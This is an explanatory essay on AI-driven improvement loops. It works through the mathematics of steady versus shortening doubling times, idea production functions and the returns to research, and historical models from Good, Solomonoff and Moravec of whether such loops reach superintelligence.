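# AI improvement loops: how shortening rounds differ from steady progress, and whether they lead to superintelligence

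## What an AI improvement loop is

An AI improvement loop is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next ones. The leading AI companies already do this to some degree. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes companies that use their own systems to speed up research and development. Experts at a CSET workshop in July 2025 disagreed about how far such automation could go.

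If each better AI system makes the next improvement come sooner, AI progress speeds up over time. Many people conclude from this that AI far beyond human ability is likely and may arrive soon. Whether they are right depends on how the loop works.

### One trip round the loop

When a company with a capable AI model wants a better one, its engineers have to write the software that trains the new model, keep that software running on thousands of chips, and test many small changes to find those that help. AI agents now do much of this work. These are AI systems that can take many steps on their own, such as editing files, running programs and reading the results.

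Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, gives examples of how the company uses its Claude models. In one standard test, staff give Claude code that trains a small AI model and ask for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. The test is small in scale, and Anthropic warns against reading its results as real training speed-ups. In another example, from live work, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer asked Claude to investigate, giving it access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude tried one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix, all in about two hours. Anthropic would have expected this to take two to three days.

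Suppose an agent finds a way to train a model with half the computing power. The company can train the same model on half its chips, or use all of them to train a better one. It trains the better one, tests it, and gives it to its engineers in place of the old model. The new model starts work on the training code for its successor. That completes one improvement round, and the calendar time it takes is the generation time. A real round combines many such changes, most of them small. Favaro and Clark describe most AI progress as incremental work in which researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again.

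As of late 2026, people still take part in every round. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), AI agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure and run experiments, and in some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. People set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. They also decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The agents' skill is uneven. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports, using OpenAI's data, that they still fail about three quarters of complex coding tasks on inference, the process of running a finished model.

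### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good set out the idea in the 1960s, long before the technology existed. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

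The stated steps lead to only one better machine. For an explosion, that machine must be able to design a machine better than itself, and so must each one after it. The argument can be extended fairly naturally to cover this. If the first ultraintelligent machine was the best that humans could design, then a machine that designs better than humans can improve on itself, and if the new machine is an even better designer, the same reasoning applies again. But this requires every new machine to be better at designing machines, and a better machine must still be possible each time.

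Repeated improvement is still not enough for an explosion, because Good's premises don't specify how long each improvement takes or how large it is. Each new machine could take a decade to arrive. The gains could also shrink with each machine, so that they added up to little. For an explosion, each improvement has to come sooner or be larger than the last. Whether that happens depends on how research works, and it can't be derived from a definition of intelligence.

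The loop needs AI that is good at AI research, and does not have to wait for the machine Good started from, one that surpasses people at everything. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why companies may automate this research before most other work. It is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, automating it would bring a large competitive advantage, and AI companies know their own workflows better than anyone else's. An acceleration could therefore begin while AI systems were still worse than people at many other tasks.

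### Help, a fixed speed-up and a growing speed-up

People often conflate three situations when they talk about "AI building AI", and these have very different consequences. To compare them, suppose human researchers working alone would need 12 months for each of the next few advances.

AI may help with research without speeding it up much. For example, agents might write a lot of code, but if the code has to wait for people to check it, an advance that used to take 12 months could still take almost that long. Anthropic has had a mild version of this problem, with human review becoming a new bottleneck as agents produced more code.

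AI may instead speed research up by a fixed factor. If coding takes up three of the 12 months and AI cuts that part to almost nothing, the advance takes nine months. Each later advance also takes nine months, so progress is faster than it was before AI, but steady. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole.

Or the speed-up may keep growing. Each better system takes over more of the work, or does its share faster, so the advances take nine months, then six, then four. The loop itself keeps accelerating progress only in this case, and the argument that improvement loops will bring superintelligence soon depends on this case. Clark made a prediction of this kind in an interview for Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), saying that AI progress would speed up in coming years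 "rather than stay the same, or diminish".

Feedback loops are not new. Chan and colleagues, including Clark, point out that better computer chips have long powered better tools for designing chips. They argue that AI might differ in how much of the work it would contribute to its successor. As AI systems replace people on a growing share of research tasks, each software advance speeds up a larger part of the whole process.

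Distinguishing a fixed speed-up from a growing one therefore requires measuring how much AI helps over several rounds, not just once. Progress could also accelerate simply because AI companies keep buying chips and hiring people. So Chan and colleagues use a stricter notion from Tom Cunningham and co-workers, "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI systems are enough to keep progress accelerating even if human labour, training hardware and other outside inputs stop growing.

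### Recursive self-improvement, intelligence explosion and superintelligence

Recursive self-improvement is AI improving AI, with the improved system doing the next round. Writers differ on whether the term still applies when humans take part. Anthropic uses it only for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote in June 2026 that AI had not reached that point. The AI Security Institute also means full automation, with no need for human intervention. Scribner (2026) uses the phrase "without human guidance" in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, while a 2026 article in Scientific American allows for "little human input". Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) uses the term most loosely, and suggests that recursive self-improvement may already be under way with humans still in the loop. People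 can therefore agree on what is happening inside the companies but disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

The broad sense is more useful for questions about pace, because a loop can have autonomy or acceleration without the other. In one future that Favaro and Clark sketch, humans set directions and judge results while the efficiency gains compound, so a loop that includes people might accelerate. A fully automated loop might slow down if the difficulty of finding improvements grew faster than the AI workforce.

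Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less, though they admit that this is tricky to turn into a precise test. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best humans at virtually all intellectual work, so a program that beats everyone only at chess or mathematics does not qualify. This definition is close to what Good meant by an ultraintelligent machine. Leopold Aschenbrenner puts it more simply in Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024) as "AI systems vastly smarter than humans".

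"Intelligence explosion" describes a pace of progress, while "superintelligence" describes a level of ability. An explosion could run out of improvements before AI reached superintelligence, and steady progress could in principle reach it without an explosion.

### What grows as the loop turns

Models of the loop mostly track two quantities. One is software quality, written *A*, which is how much AI capability a fixed amount of compute yields. Compute is the computing power that companies use to train and run AI and to test research ideas. *A* rises when a new method trains a more capable model on the same chips or lets an existing model do the same work on fewer chips. Chan and colleagues would like *A* to cover both kinds of gain, but they concede that nobody yet knows how to weigh one against the other, and no available measurement combines them as neatly as the models do.

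The other quantity is effective research labour, *E*, the total research work that humans and AI do, measured in equivalent human researchers. If a company employs 1,000 researchers and its AI systems do as much research as another 500 would, *E* is 1,500.

*E* could become very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, tokens being the word-sized pieces of text that a model produces. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or one working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives

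10,000,000,000,000 ÷ 500,000 = 20,000,000 researchers.

A company could run an estimated 20 million AI researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, if AI systems matched expert researchers and cost no more to operate than today's do. The AI systems of 2026 do not yet match expert researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands of researchers, but 20 million would not make progress thousands of times faster than a few thousand do, because many of them would duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results.

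In the loop, a rise in *A* makes the AI researchers more numerous or more capable, which raises *E*, and the extra research labour raises *A* again. For example, if a new method halves the compute that each AI researcher uses, the same chips can run twice as many researchers, all of whom can look for the next such method.

### Software loops and hardware loops

None of these steps requires a new chip. Chan and colleagues use "software advances" to mean improvements in the data, algorithms, code and processes of AI research. A company can use such an improvement almost immediately on all the chips it already has. Faster code for running models might be in use within days. A new model takes longer, because the largest training runs can last three months or more. A round of the software loop therefore takes between days and months. An intelligence explosion that came from software advances alone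 would be *software-driven*.

AI can also improve hardware, through two slower loops. In the chip-design loop, AI helps engineers design better chips, which later run better AI. This has already begun. Chan and colleagues cite AlphaChip, a Google system that helps lay out the components of a chip. A finished design still has to be manufactured, and it doesn't improve chips already in use. In the chip-production loop, AI would help make more chips, for instance by advancing the robotics that could automate their production. That loop depends on building factories and the machines in them. Both loops typically take years per round.

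The loops also reinforce each other. More and better chips make it possible to run more AI researchers and more experiments, and Chan and colleagues expect that AI-driven hardware advances would make an intelligence explosion more likely. But the software loop could repeat many times while a single chip factory is being built, so they look to software first for any near-term acceleration.

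## Steady rounds and shortening rounds compared

When people say that AI improves at a constant rate, they can mean that a quantity grows linearly, by a fixed amount each year, or exponentially, by a fixed percentage each year. Under exponential growth, the doubling time stays the same.

Suppose that software quality, *A*, starts at 1 and reaches 2 after 4.5 months. If it grows linearly, it gains 1 every 4.5 months and takes almost 192 years to reach 512. If it grows exponentially, it doubles every 4.5 months, or grows about 17% a month, and reaches 512 after nine doublings. That takes 40.5 months, or less than three and a half years. An observer who saw only the first 4.5 months could not tell which was happening.

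In discussions of AI, "steady" progress usually means exponential progress. Chan and colleagues describe the progress of the last few years as "rapid but largely steady", and they use an estimate of software progress expressed as a doubling time.

### Exponential growth already compounds

Steady exponential growth already contains a feedback loop, so a feedback loop alone doesn't turn steady growth into accelerating growth. In a 2018 post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten gave the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest. The interest earns interest, so the balance grows exponentially, but it takes about 70 years to double and never makes the owner suddenly rich. Growth at a higher rate needn't feel like an explosion either. Felten pointed out that computing power had grown by about 60% a year for decades, a roughly ten-billion-fold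 increase, and he judged that its effect on society had been gradual.

AI could compound in the same way. Suppose an AI system that is twice as good adds twice as much to *A* each month. Each system then contributes more to its successor than the previous one did, much as Good imagined. But *A* still grows by the same percentage every month, so its doubling time stays constant.

Doublings of *A* come sooner and sooner only if each doubling more than doubles the monthly gain. Growth is then super-exponential, meaning the percentage growth rate keeps rising.

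A common equation covers all of these cases. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, discusses it at length:

rate of change of *A* = *k* × *A*ᵖ

Here *k* is a constant that sets the overall speed, and the exponent *p* sets how strongly the monthly gain depends on *A*. If *p* is 0, the gain is the same however good the AI is, and growth is linear. If *p* is 1, the gain is proportional to *A* and growth is exponential. Values between 0 and 1 give growth faster than linear but slower than exponential, and values above 1 give super-exponential growth.

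Under this equation, each doubling takes 2 to the power (1 − *p*) times as long as the one before. This ratio is 1 for exponential growth and 2 for linear growth, where each doubling requires twice as much growth as the last at the same speed. If the ratio is below 1, the doublings are getting shorter.

### Nine doublings at three paces

A doubling differs from an improvement round. A nine-month round that quadruples *A* has a doubling time of 4.5 months, the same as a 4.5-month round that doubles it. Doublings can therefore shorten because rounds get shorter or because each round achieves more. For the arithmetic that follows, we can safely assume that each round doubles *A* exactly once.

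Chan and colleagues used doublings to estimate how quickly a software loop might accelerate. They assumed that AI does all the research and that effective research labour grows in proportion to software quality, and they left out possible bottlenecks from compute and data. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double the efficiency of companies' AI training. In their model, each later doubling takes about 0.76 times as long as the one before. They derived this ratio from historical estimates of what extra research labour achieves and how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

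The table compares this with a constant pace and with an illustrative case in which each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the last. It gives the total months elapsed at the end of each doubling.

| Doublings completed | Software quality | Constant pace | Each 0.76 times as long | Each 1.2 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 9.0 | 7.9 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 8 | 13.5 | 10.6 | 16.4 |
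| 4 | 16 | 18.0 | 12.6 | 24.2 |
| 5 | 32 | 22.5 | 14.1 | 33.5 |
| 6 | 64 | 27.0 | 15.2 | 44.7 |
| 7 | 128 | 31.5 | 16.1 | 58.1 |
| 8 | 256 | 36.0 | 16.8 | 74.2 |
| 9 | 512 | 40.5 | 17.3 | 93.6 |

The three cases are hard to tell apart at first. The second doubling arrives after 7.9 months in the shortening series, 9.0 in the constant one and 9.9 in the lengthening one, and a measurement of real AI progress could easily be off by more than these differences. The shortening series finishes all nine doublings in under a year and a half. By then, the constant series has not quite finished its fourth. The lengthening series takes almost eight years to finish all nine, though its progress is still faster than linear.

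The totals come from a geometric sum, a sum in which each term is the previous one multiplied by a fixed ratio. Call the first term *a*, the ratio *q* and the number of terms *n*. The total is

*S* = *a* + *aq* + *aq*² + … + *aq*ⁿ⁻¹

Multiplying everything by *q* gives almost the same list of terms, except that the first has gone and a new one, *aq*ⁿ, has joined at the end. Subtracting the second list from the first cancels everything in the middle:

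*S* − *qS* = *a* − *aq*ⁿ, so *S* = *a* × (1 − *q*ⁿ) ÷ (1 − *q*)

With a first doubling of 4.5 months and the ratio that Chan and colleagues use, which is 0.763 before rounding to 0.76, this gives

4.5 × (1 − 0.763⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.763) ≈ 17.3 months

Chan and colleagues round this to 17 months. They chose nine doublings to find when AI progress would be ten times as fast as it is today. Each doubling of *A* raises the growth rate by about 31%, so a tenfold increase takes around 8.5 doublings, which they rounded up for simplicity. At that pace, a year of progress at today's speed would take about five weeks. Software quality would by then be several hundred times higher than today, having passed the tenfold mark much earlier.

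The 17 months start when AI research becomes fully automated. The calculation doesn't give a date for that, so the 17 months can't be counted from 2026.

The input of 4.5 months is also ambiguous, because progress in a continuous version of the model already speeds up during the first doubling. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that 4.5 months could be the actual length of the first doubling, or it could describe only the growth rate at the very start. On the second reading, the first doubling takes 3.94 months, and all nine take about 15.2 months instead of 17.3. This difference of about two months comes entirely from the meaning of "doubling time" and is small compared with the other uncertainties here.

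### A large fixed speed-up can be quicker

Steady rounds can be faster than shortening ones. If AI made research ten times as fast once and never sped it up again, each doubling would take 0.45 months. Nine doublings would take about four months, compared with 17.3 months for the shortening series. Any fixed speed-up of more than about 2.3 times would complete these nine doublings sooner than the shortening series.

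Ord points out that a fixed speed-up could also be dangerous. If AI made the whole trajectory ten times as fast without changing its shape, the world would go through a decade of progress every year, which could be very hard to manage even though growth would not be explosive in the mathematical sense. A series of shortening rounds eventually overtakes any fixed speed-up if it can continue for long enough. Whether it does so early enough to matter depends on the size of the speed-up and how many doublings are available.

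### When endless rounds fit into a finite time

If the ratio is below 1, *q*ⁿ shrinks towards zero as the number of doublings grows, and the total approaches *a* ÷ (1 − *q*). For the series above this is

4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.763) ≈ 19 months

The total time never passes 19 months, however many doublings are added. The first nine take 17.3 months, and the infinitely many that follow fit into the remaining seven weeks or so. In the model, *A* therefore goes to infinity at a finite date, which is called singular growth.

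In this series, the twentieth doubling takes about 19 hours and the thirtieth a little over an hour, while a large training run takes months. Chan and colleagues note that some research problems have to be solved in sequence and that hardware speed is limited, so the model must fail before the final date, when it predicts infinite software quality. It could still be useful if it describes the earlier doublings well.

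It is easy to assume that a finite end date follows whenever rounds keep getting shorter. It does not. Suppose that the first round takes 4.5 months, the second 4.5 ÷ 2, the third 4.5 ÷ 3, and so on:

4.5 + 2.25 + 1.5 + 1.125 + 0.9 + …

Each round is shorter than the last, and their lengths approach zero, but the total time has no limit. The third and fourth rounds each take at least 1.125 months, so together they take more than 2.25. The fifth to eighth rounds each take at least 4.5 ÷ 8 months, so together they also take more than 2.25. The same is true of the next eight rounds, the next sixteen, and so on, with each group twice as large as the one before. Since there is always another group that adds at least 2.25 months, the total eventually exceeds any number of months.

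The reason is that the percentage by which each round shortens gets smaller. The second round is 50% shorter than the first, the third is about 33% shorter than the second, the tenth is 10% shorter than the ninth, and the hundredth is only 1% shorter than the ninety-ninth. In the geometric series, every round is about 24% shorter than the one before.

Yet the first nine rounds of this endless series take only 12.7 months, compared with 17.3 for the series with a finite total. It stays ahead for dozens of rounds, and its total doesn't pass 19 months until the thirty-eighth. Knowing whether the total is finite therefore helps little in predicting how soon the early rounds arrive. Only the first nine rounds matter for predicting when AI will be 500 times more efficient.

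The same holds for growth rates. Ord gives the example of an intelligence measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If the pattern continues, growth is super-exponential and soon becomes extremely fast, but the measure is finite at every date. Rising percentages are therefore evidence of acceleration but not of a singularity. Whether a singularity occurs depends on how quickly the duration of a round falls towards zero.

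### Solomonoff's model and Moravec's refinement

The idea that an automated research community could in theory reach infinite capability is about forty years old. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, noticed that the price of computing power halved about every four years and asked what would happen once machines did part of the research behind that trend.

Ord gives a simplified version in which AI does all the work of making computers faster. Each doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed of the AI researchers, so they complete the next doubling in half the time. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months. These times form a geometric series with a ratio of one half, so infinitely many doublings take 2 ÷ (1 − 0.5), or four years, after which computers in this model become infinitely fast.

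The original model is more gradual because people have to buy the machines. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) uses two linked equations. In the first, the community of computer scientists, human and artificial, grows according to how much people spend on AI computers and how much computing power a dollar buys. In the second, the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the size of that community. When the artificial community is as large as the human one, the price of computing halves every two years instead of every four.

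The model reaches infinity at a finite date for every positive level of spending, but the date varies greatly with spending even when the feedback is the same. If a year's spending would buy machines equal to the whole human community at the starting price, the model reaches infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.51 years.

Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally. He wrote that such infinities are usually a sign that the equations are breaking down, and he most doubted that computing could keep getting cheaper, since this had required one radically new technology after another. He still thought that, before the equations broke down, the research community would very likely grow a hundredfold within about 11 years of machines matching the human community, assuming the middle level of spending.

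Solomonoff's result relies on the strong assumption that research labour keeps multiplying the power of computers at an undiminished rate. The roboticist Hans Moravec explored weaker assumptions in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). He began with a similar model, in which each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed by a fixed factor, but judged it "surely too optimistic" because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. When he assumed that computing power grew only in proportion to knowledge, progress was exponential, but when he assumed that it grew as the square of knowledge, progress again became infinite in a finite time. The square would apply if better knowledge made each computer faster and also increased the number of computers to the same degree.

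Ord restates Moravec's finding in terms of generations of machines, which links it to the two series above. If the machines of the *n*th generation are *n* times as fast as the first, the *n*th round takes 4.5 ÷ *n* months, and the total time grows without limit. If they are *n*² times as fast, the rounds take 4.5, 4.5 ÷ 4, 4.5 ÷ 9 months and so on, and infinitely many rounds take only about 7.4 months in total. For the total to stay finite, computer speed only has to rise somewhat faster than in a straight line, and does not have to double with each generation.

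Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, then looked for the border between the two outcomes, using the exponent *p* from the equation for *A*. With any exponent above 1, *A* reaches infinity at a finite date, but that date moves further and further away as the exponent approaches 1. Chan and colleagues' figures correspond to an exponent of 1.39. If it were 1.01 and the first doubling still took 4.5 months, each doubling would be about 0.7% shorter than the last. Nine doublings would take 39.4 months, only slightly less than the 40.5 months they would take at a constant pace, and *A* would reach infinity after 54 years.

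Moravec also found a form of super-exponential growth with no end date. If the rate of change is *A* multiplied by one plus the logarithm of *A*, the result is a double exponential, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. Squaring the logarithm brings the end date back. These differences are far too small to detect in data about AI research, so a claim that the loop is "on track for a singularity" is much harder to support than a claim that doublings are currently getting shorter.

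A super-exponential curve with a finite end date can fit the past very well and still break down decades before that date, once some factor outside the equation starts to matter. Li and colleagues recount that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted such a curve to two thousand years of world population, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. According to Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, the world's population stopped following the curve after 1970.

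### Steady on which scale?

All the comparisons so far depend on a measure for which doubling has a clear meaning. Many measures of AI ability lack this property, and changing the scale can make the same progress look accelerating instead of steady.

The clearest case is chess, where players have Elo ratings. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% in their games, counting a draw as half a win, which gives odds of about 1.8 to 1. Each additional 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8 again, so a 200-point lead gives odds of about 3.2 to 1.

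Felten plotted computer chess ratings from the 1980s onwards and found a remarkably straight line, rising by about 50 Elo points a year. The same linear progress in Elo is exponential when measured as a program's odds against a fixed opponent, because each 50-point gain raises those odds by about a third, which doubles them about every 2.4 years.

Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), the next post in Felten's series, acknowledges that both scales make the same predictions, and that anyone can turn a linear measure into an exponential one or back. Felten preferred Elo points because chess officials had adopted them long before the debate about AI, and because the US Chess Federation divides human players into classes that are each 200 points wide. Ord instead treats playing strength, which gives the odds directly, as more fundamental, with Elo as its logarithm. Neither argument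 seems to settle which description is right. Convention among chess officials is weak evidence about the nature of skill, and winning odds can exaggerate small differences between players who almost never make mistakes.

The same problem affects the best-known measures of general AI progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI test results into one score, has risen in a nearly straight line. The evaluator METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task an AI system can complete about half the time, have grown at least exponentially. A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argues that the graphs of these two measures are essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis. It also argues against treating ability as proportional to the time horizon, because the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to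 Opus 4.6 would then be a bigger advance than everything that came before Opus 4.5.

Progress that accelerates on one scale can slow down on another. Suppose a system makes one mistake in 100 tasks, its successor makes one in 1,000, and the next makes one in 10,000. The number of tasks per mistake grows tenfold each time, but the success rate rises by less each time, from 99% to 99.9% to 99.99%. Ord points out that if the average time between mistakes went to infinity, the system would have become perfectly reliable at that kind of task. This would be impressive, but not infinite intelligence, and the system might still be poor at other kinds of work.

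A statement that AI progress is steady or accelerating is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a measure. Software quality, at least when it stands for efficiency, has a definite meaning however one defines intelligence. Doubling it means getting the same result from half the compute. But efficiency is only loosely related to what people care about. A system that runs on a 512th of the compute might allow a company to build a vastly more capable one, or only a somewhat better one.

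Felten used chess to object to Good's argument. Computing power and chess algorithms improved exponentially, but computers' chess ratings rose only linearly. If designing better machines is like playing chess, enormous gains in a machine's intelligence might bring only modest gains in its ability to design the next machine. In one version that Felten worked out, intelligence improves at a rate proportional to its logarithm, so it grows barely faster than linearly.

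The chess record can't settle this, because chess programs don't design their successors. It shows how much playing skill came from better computers and algorithms, but not how much faster a more skilled system would make the next improvement. If rounds in a loop were shortening, the change would still be visible on a logarithmic scale. Suppose that every doubling of software quality adds the same number of points to an Elo-like rating of AI ability. At a constant pace, the rating climbs in a straight line, with nine equal steps in 40.5 months. If the doublings shorten, it climbs the same nine steps in 17.3 months, each step takes less time than the last, and the line bends upwards. Felten doubts whether the doublings would shorten at all, which depends on whether each better system speeds up research by more than the remaining problems slow it down.

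## Whether better AI outpaces the growing difficulty of research

Each round produces a better AI, which adds research labour, but it also uses up the easiest improvements, so the next improvement takes more labour to find. The next round is shorter if the available labour grows faster than the labour needed, and longer if it grows more slowly, even though a better AI is doing the work.

Two writers on AI described this contest before anyone tried to measure it. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky asked how much an AI gains if it uses its intelligence to become more intelligent, then reinvests that gain in the same way. He called this the "returns on cognitive reinvestment". In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom defined the rate of improvement as "optimization power" (the skilled effort that goes into improving a system) divided by "recalcitrance" (how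 hard the system is to improve). An AI that works on itself increases optimization power, but recalcitrance also increases as the easy improvements run out. Neither writer could say which would rise faster. Economists had been measuring a similar contest in other fields, and most current estimates for AI use their methods.

### Why steady progress takes more and more researchers

Computer chips are the classic example of research getting harder. From the early 1970s to the 2010s, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a trend called Moore's law. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated that keeping up this pace had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by wages.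 They also found that research had become harder in agriculture and drug development.

Ideas get harder to find because researchers tend to try the easy and promising ones first. Adding many researchers to a field at once also brings diminishing returns, because they duplicate each other's work. A company that doubles its staff sees the effect of duplication immediately, while ideas get harder to find only as the field uses up the easier ones. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites a review of many earlier studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns from adding research effort.

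AI agents that do research may also find improvements increasingly hard to make. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's comparison of what it costs people and AI agents to find further ways to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train faster. People's work cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up. The agent found its first improvements cheaply, but its progress roughly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. This is weak evidence, because the agent's results come from a single run. The comparison also tests only more work by the same AI, whereas each round of an improvement loop brings a better AI, which might find improvements that its predecessor would have missed at any price.

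### The idea production function

An *idea production function* is an equation for how quickly research effort produces progress. Chan and colleagues use a standard form that goes back to work by Jones in 1995. With software quality *A* and effective research labour *E*, it is

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

The left side is the rate at which *A* rises, and the sign ^ means "to the power of". Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, which is easier to interpret:

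growth rate of *A* = *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β

The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra labour helps at any one moment. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling them raises the rate by only 41%, because 2^0.5 is about 1.41.

The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, after accounting for earlier discoveries that make later ones easier, such as better tools. If β is above 0, a team of fixed size improves software more and more slowly in percentage terms. If β is 1, the team's percentage growth rate halves each time *A* doubles. To keep the growth rate constant, *E*^λ has to rise as fast as *A*^β, which the chip industry achieved for decades by hiring more researchers.

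Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that effective research labour is proportional to software quality, so that *E* = *kA* for some constant *k*. Putting this into the equation gives

growth rate of *A* = (*kA*)^λ ÷ *A*^β = *c* × *A*^(λ − β)

where *c* is another constant, equal to *k*^λ. This is the earlier equation for the growth of *A*, with *p* equal to 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates when *p* is above 1, so λ has to be larger than β. The returns to research effort are

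*r* = λ ÷ β

so progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, stays exponential if *r* is exactly 1, and slows down if *r* is below 1.

Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which makes *r* about 1.39. The difference between the exponents is 0.39, so each doubling takes 2^(−0.39), or 0.76, times as long as the last. This ratio produces the series of nine doublings in 17 months. Research gets so much harder over those nine doublings that a team of fixed size would end up improving software at about a five-hundredth of its original percentage rate. Progress still accelerates because the AI workforce grows 512-fold and the model includes no loss from duplicated work.

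### What different values of *r* mean

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses a toy model to illustrate how better AI could offset the growing difficulty of research. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of the software. The same chips can then run two AI researchers, and after the next doubling they can run four. Whether progress speeds up depends on how many papers each further doubling needs.

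| Papers needed for each doubling | Months each doubling takes | Value of *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 2, then 6, then 18 | 2, then 3, then 4.5 | 0.63 |
| 2, then 4, then 8 | 2, then 2, then 2 | 1 |
| 2, then 3, then 4.5 | 2, then 1.5, then 1.1 | 1.71 |

Doublings get harder in all three cases, but progress accelerates only in the last, where each doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the one before and there are twice as many researchers to write them. If the number of researchers doubles each time, progress slows down only if the number of papers needed more than doubles.

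*r* is the number of times software quality doubles when total research to date doubles. If *r* is 0.63, doubling all past research produces less than one doubling of software quality, so the AI workforce grows too slowly to keep up the pace of progress. An *r* of exactly 1 would be a coincidence, though Forethought suggests that governments could hold progress near a constant pace by restricting it when it sped up and relaxing the restrictions when it slowed.

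Progress can be fast even when *r* is below 1. Forethought considers a case in which full automation has already cut the doubling time to one month. With an *r* of 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times better in a bit under a year before the slowdown becomes severe. With an *r* of 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. The initial jump in speed comes from replacing thousands of human researchers with a much larger AI workforce, and *r* determines whether progress then keeps accelerating.

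The threshold of 1 also depends on *E* being proportional to *A*. This assumption is reasonable when software improvements reduce the compute needed to run AI, since the same chips can then run proportionally more AI researchers. It is less certain when they reduce the compute needed for training, because it is unclear how many old AI researchers would match one improved researcher. Chan and colleagues treat the two kinds of gain as equivalent, but call this assumption potentially questionable.

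Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling training efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. Older research they cite, on the trade-off between training and running models, implies that each point is worth about as much as having 16% to 35% more AI researchers. Together, these figures imply that doubling training efficiency is worth roughly as much as multiplying the AI workforce by two to four. On this evidence, it is cautious to assume that the effective workforce grows in proportion to training efficiency, but the workforce figures combine two studies of different tasks and different generations of models.

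More generally, suppose each doubling of *A* multiplies *E* by 2^*s*. Progress then accelerates if *s* × *r* is above 1. While humans still do much of the research, *s* is probably well below 1, because better AI adds to only part of the total. If *s* is 0.5, *r* has to exceed 2. If better AI researchers contribute more than in the simple model, and *s* is 1.5, an *r* above 0.67 is enough. We therefore can't tell from *r* alone whether a partly automated loop is accelerating.

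### The same *r* can mean fast or slow acceleration

The speed of the acceleration depends on λ − β, which can vary widely for the same ratio *r*, although debates about the loop often focus on whether *r* is above 1. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, sets λ to 0.4 and β to 0.32 for software by default, which gives an *r* of 1.25. If research labour grew in proportion to *A*, each doubling of *A* would take 2^(−0.08), or about 0.95, times as long as the last, so progress would accelerate only slightly.

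If *r* stays at Chan and colleagues' 1.39 and only λ changes, from 1.40 to 0.4, β becomes 0.29 and each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last instead of 0.76. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 30 doublings instead of eight or nine. If the first doubling again takes 4.5 months, reaching that speed takes about four and a half years instead of about a year and a half.

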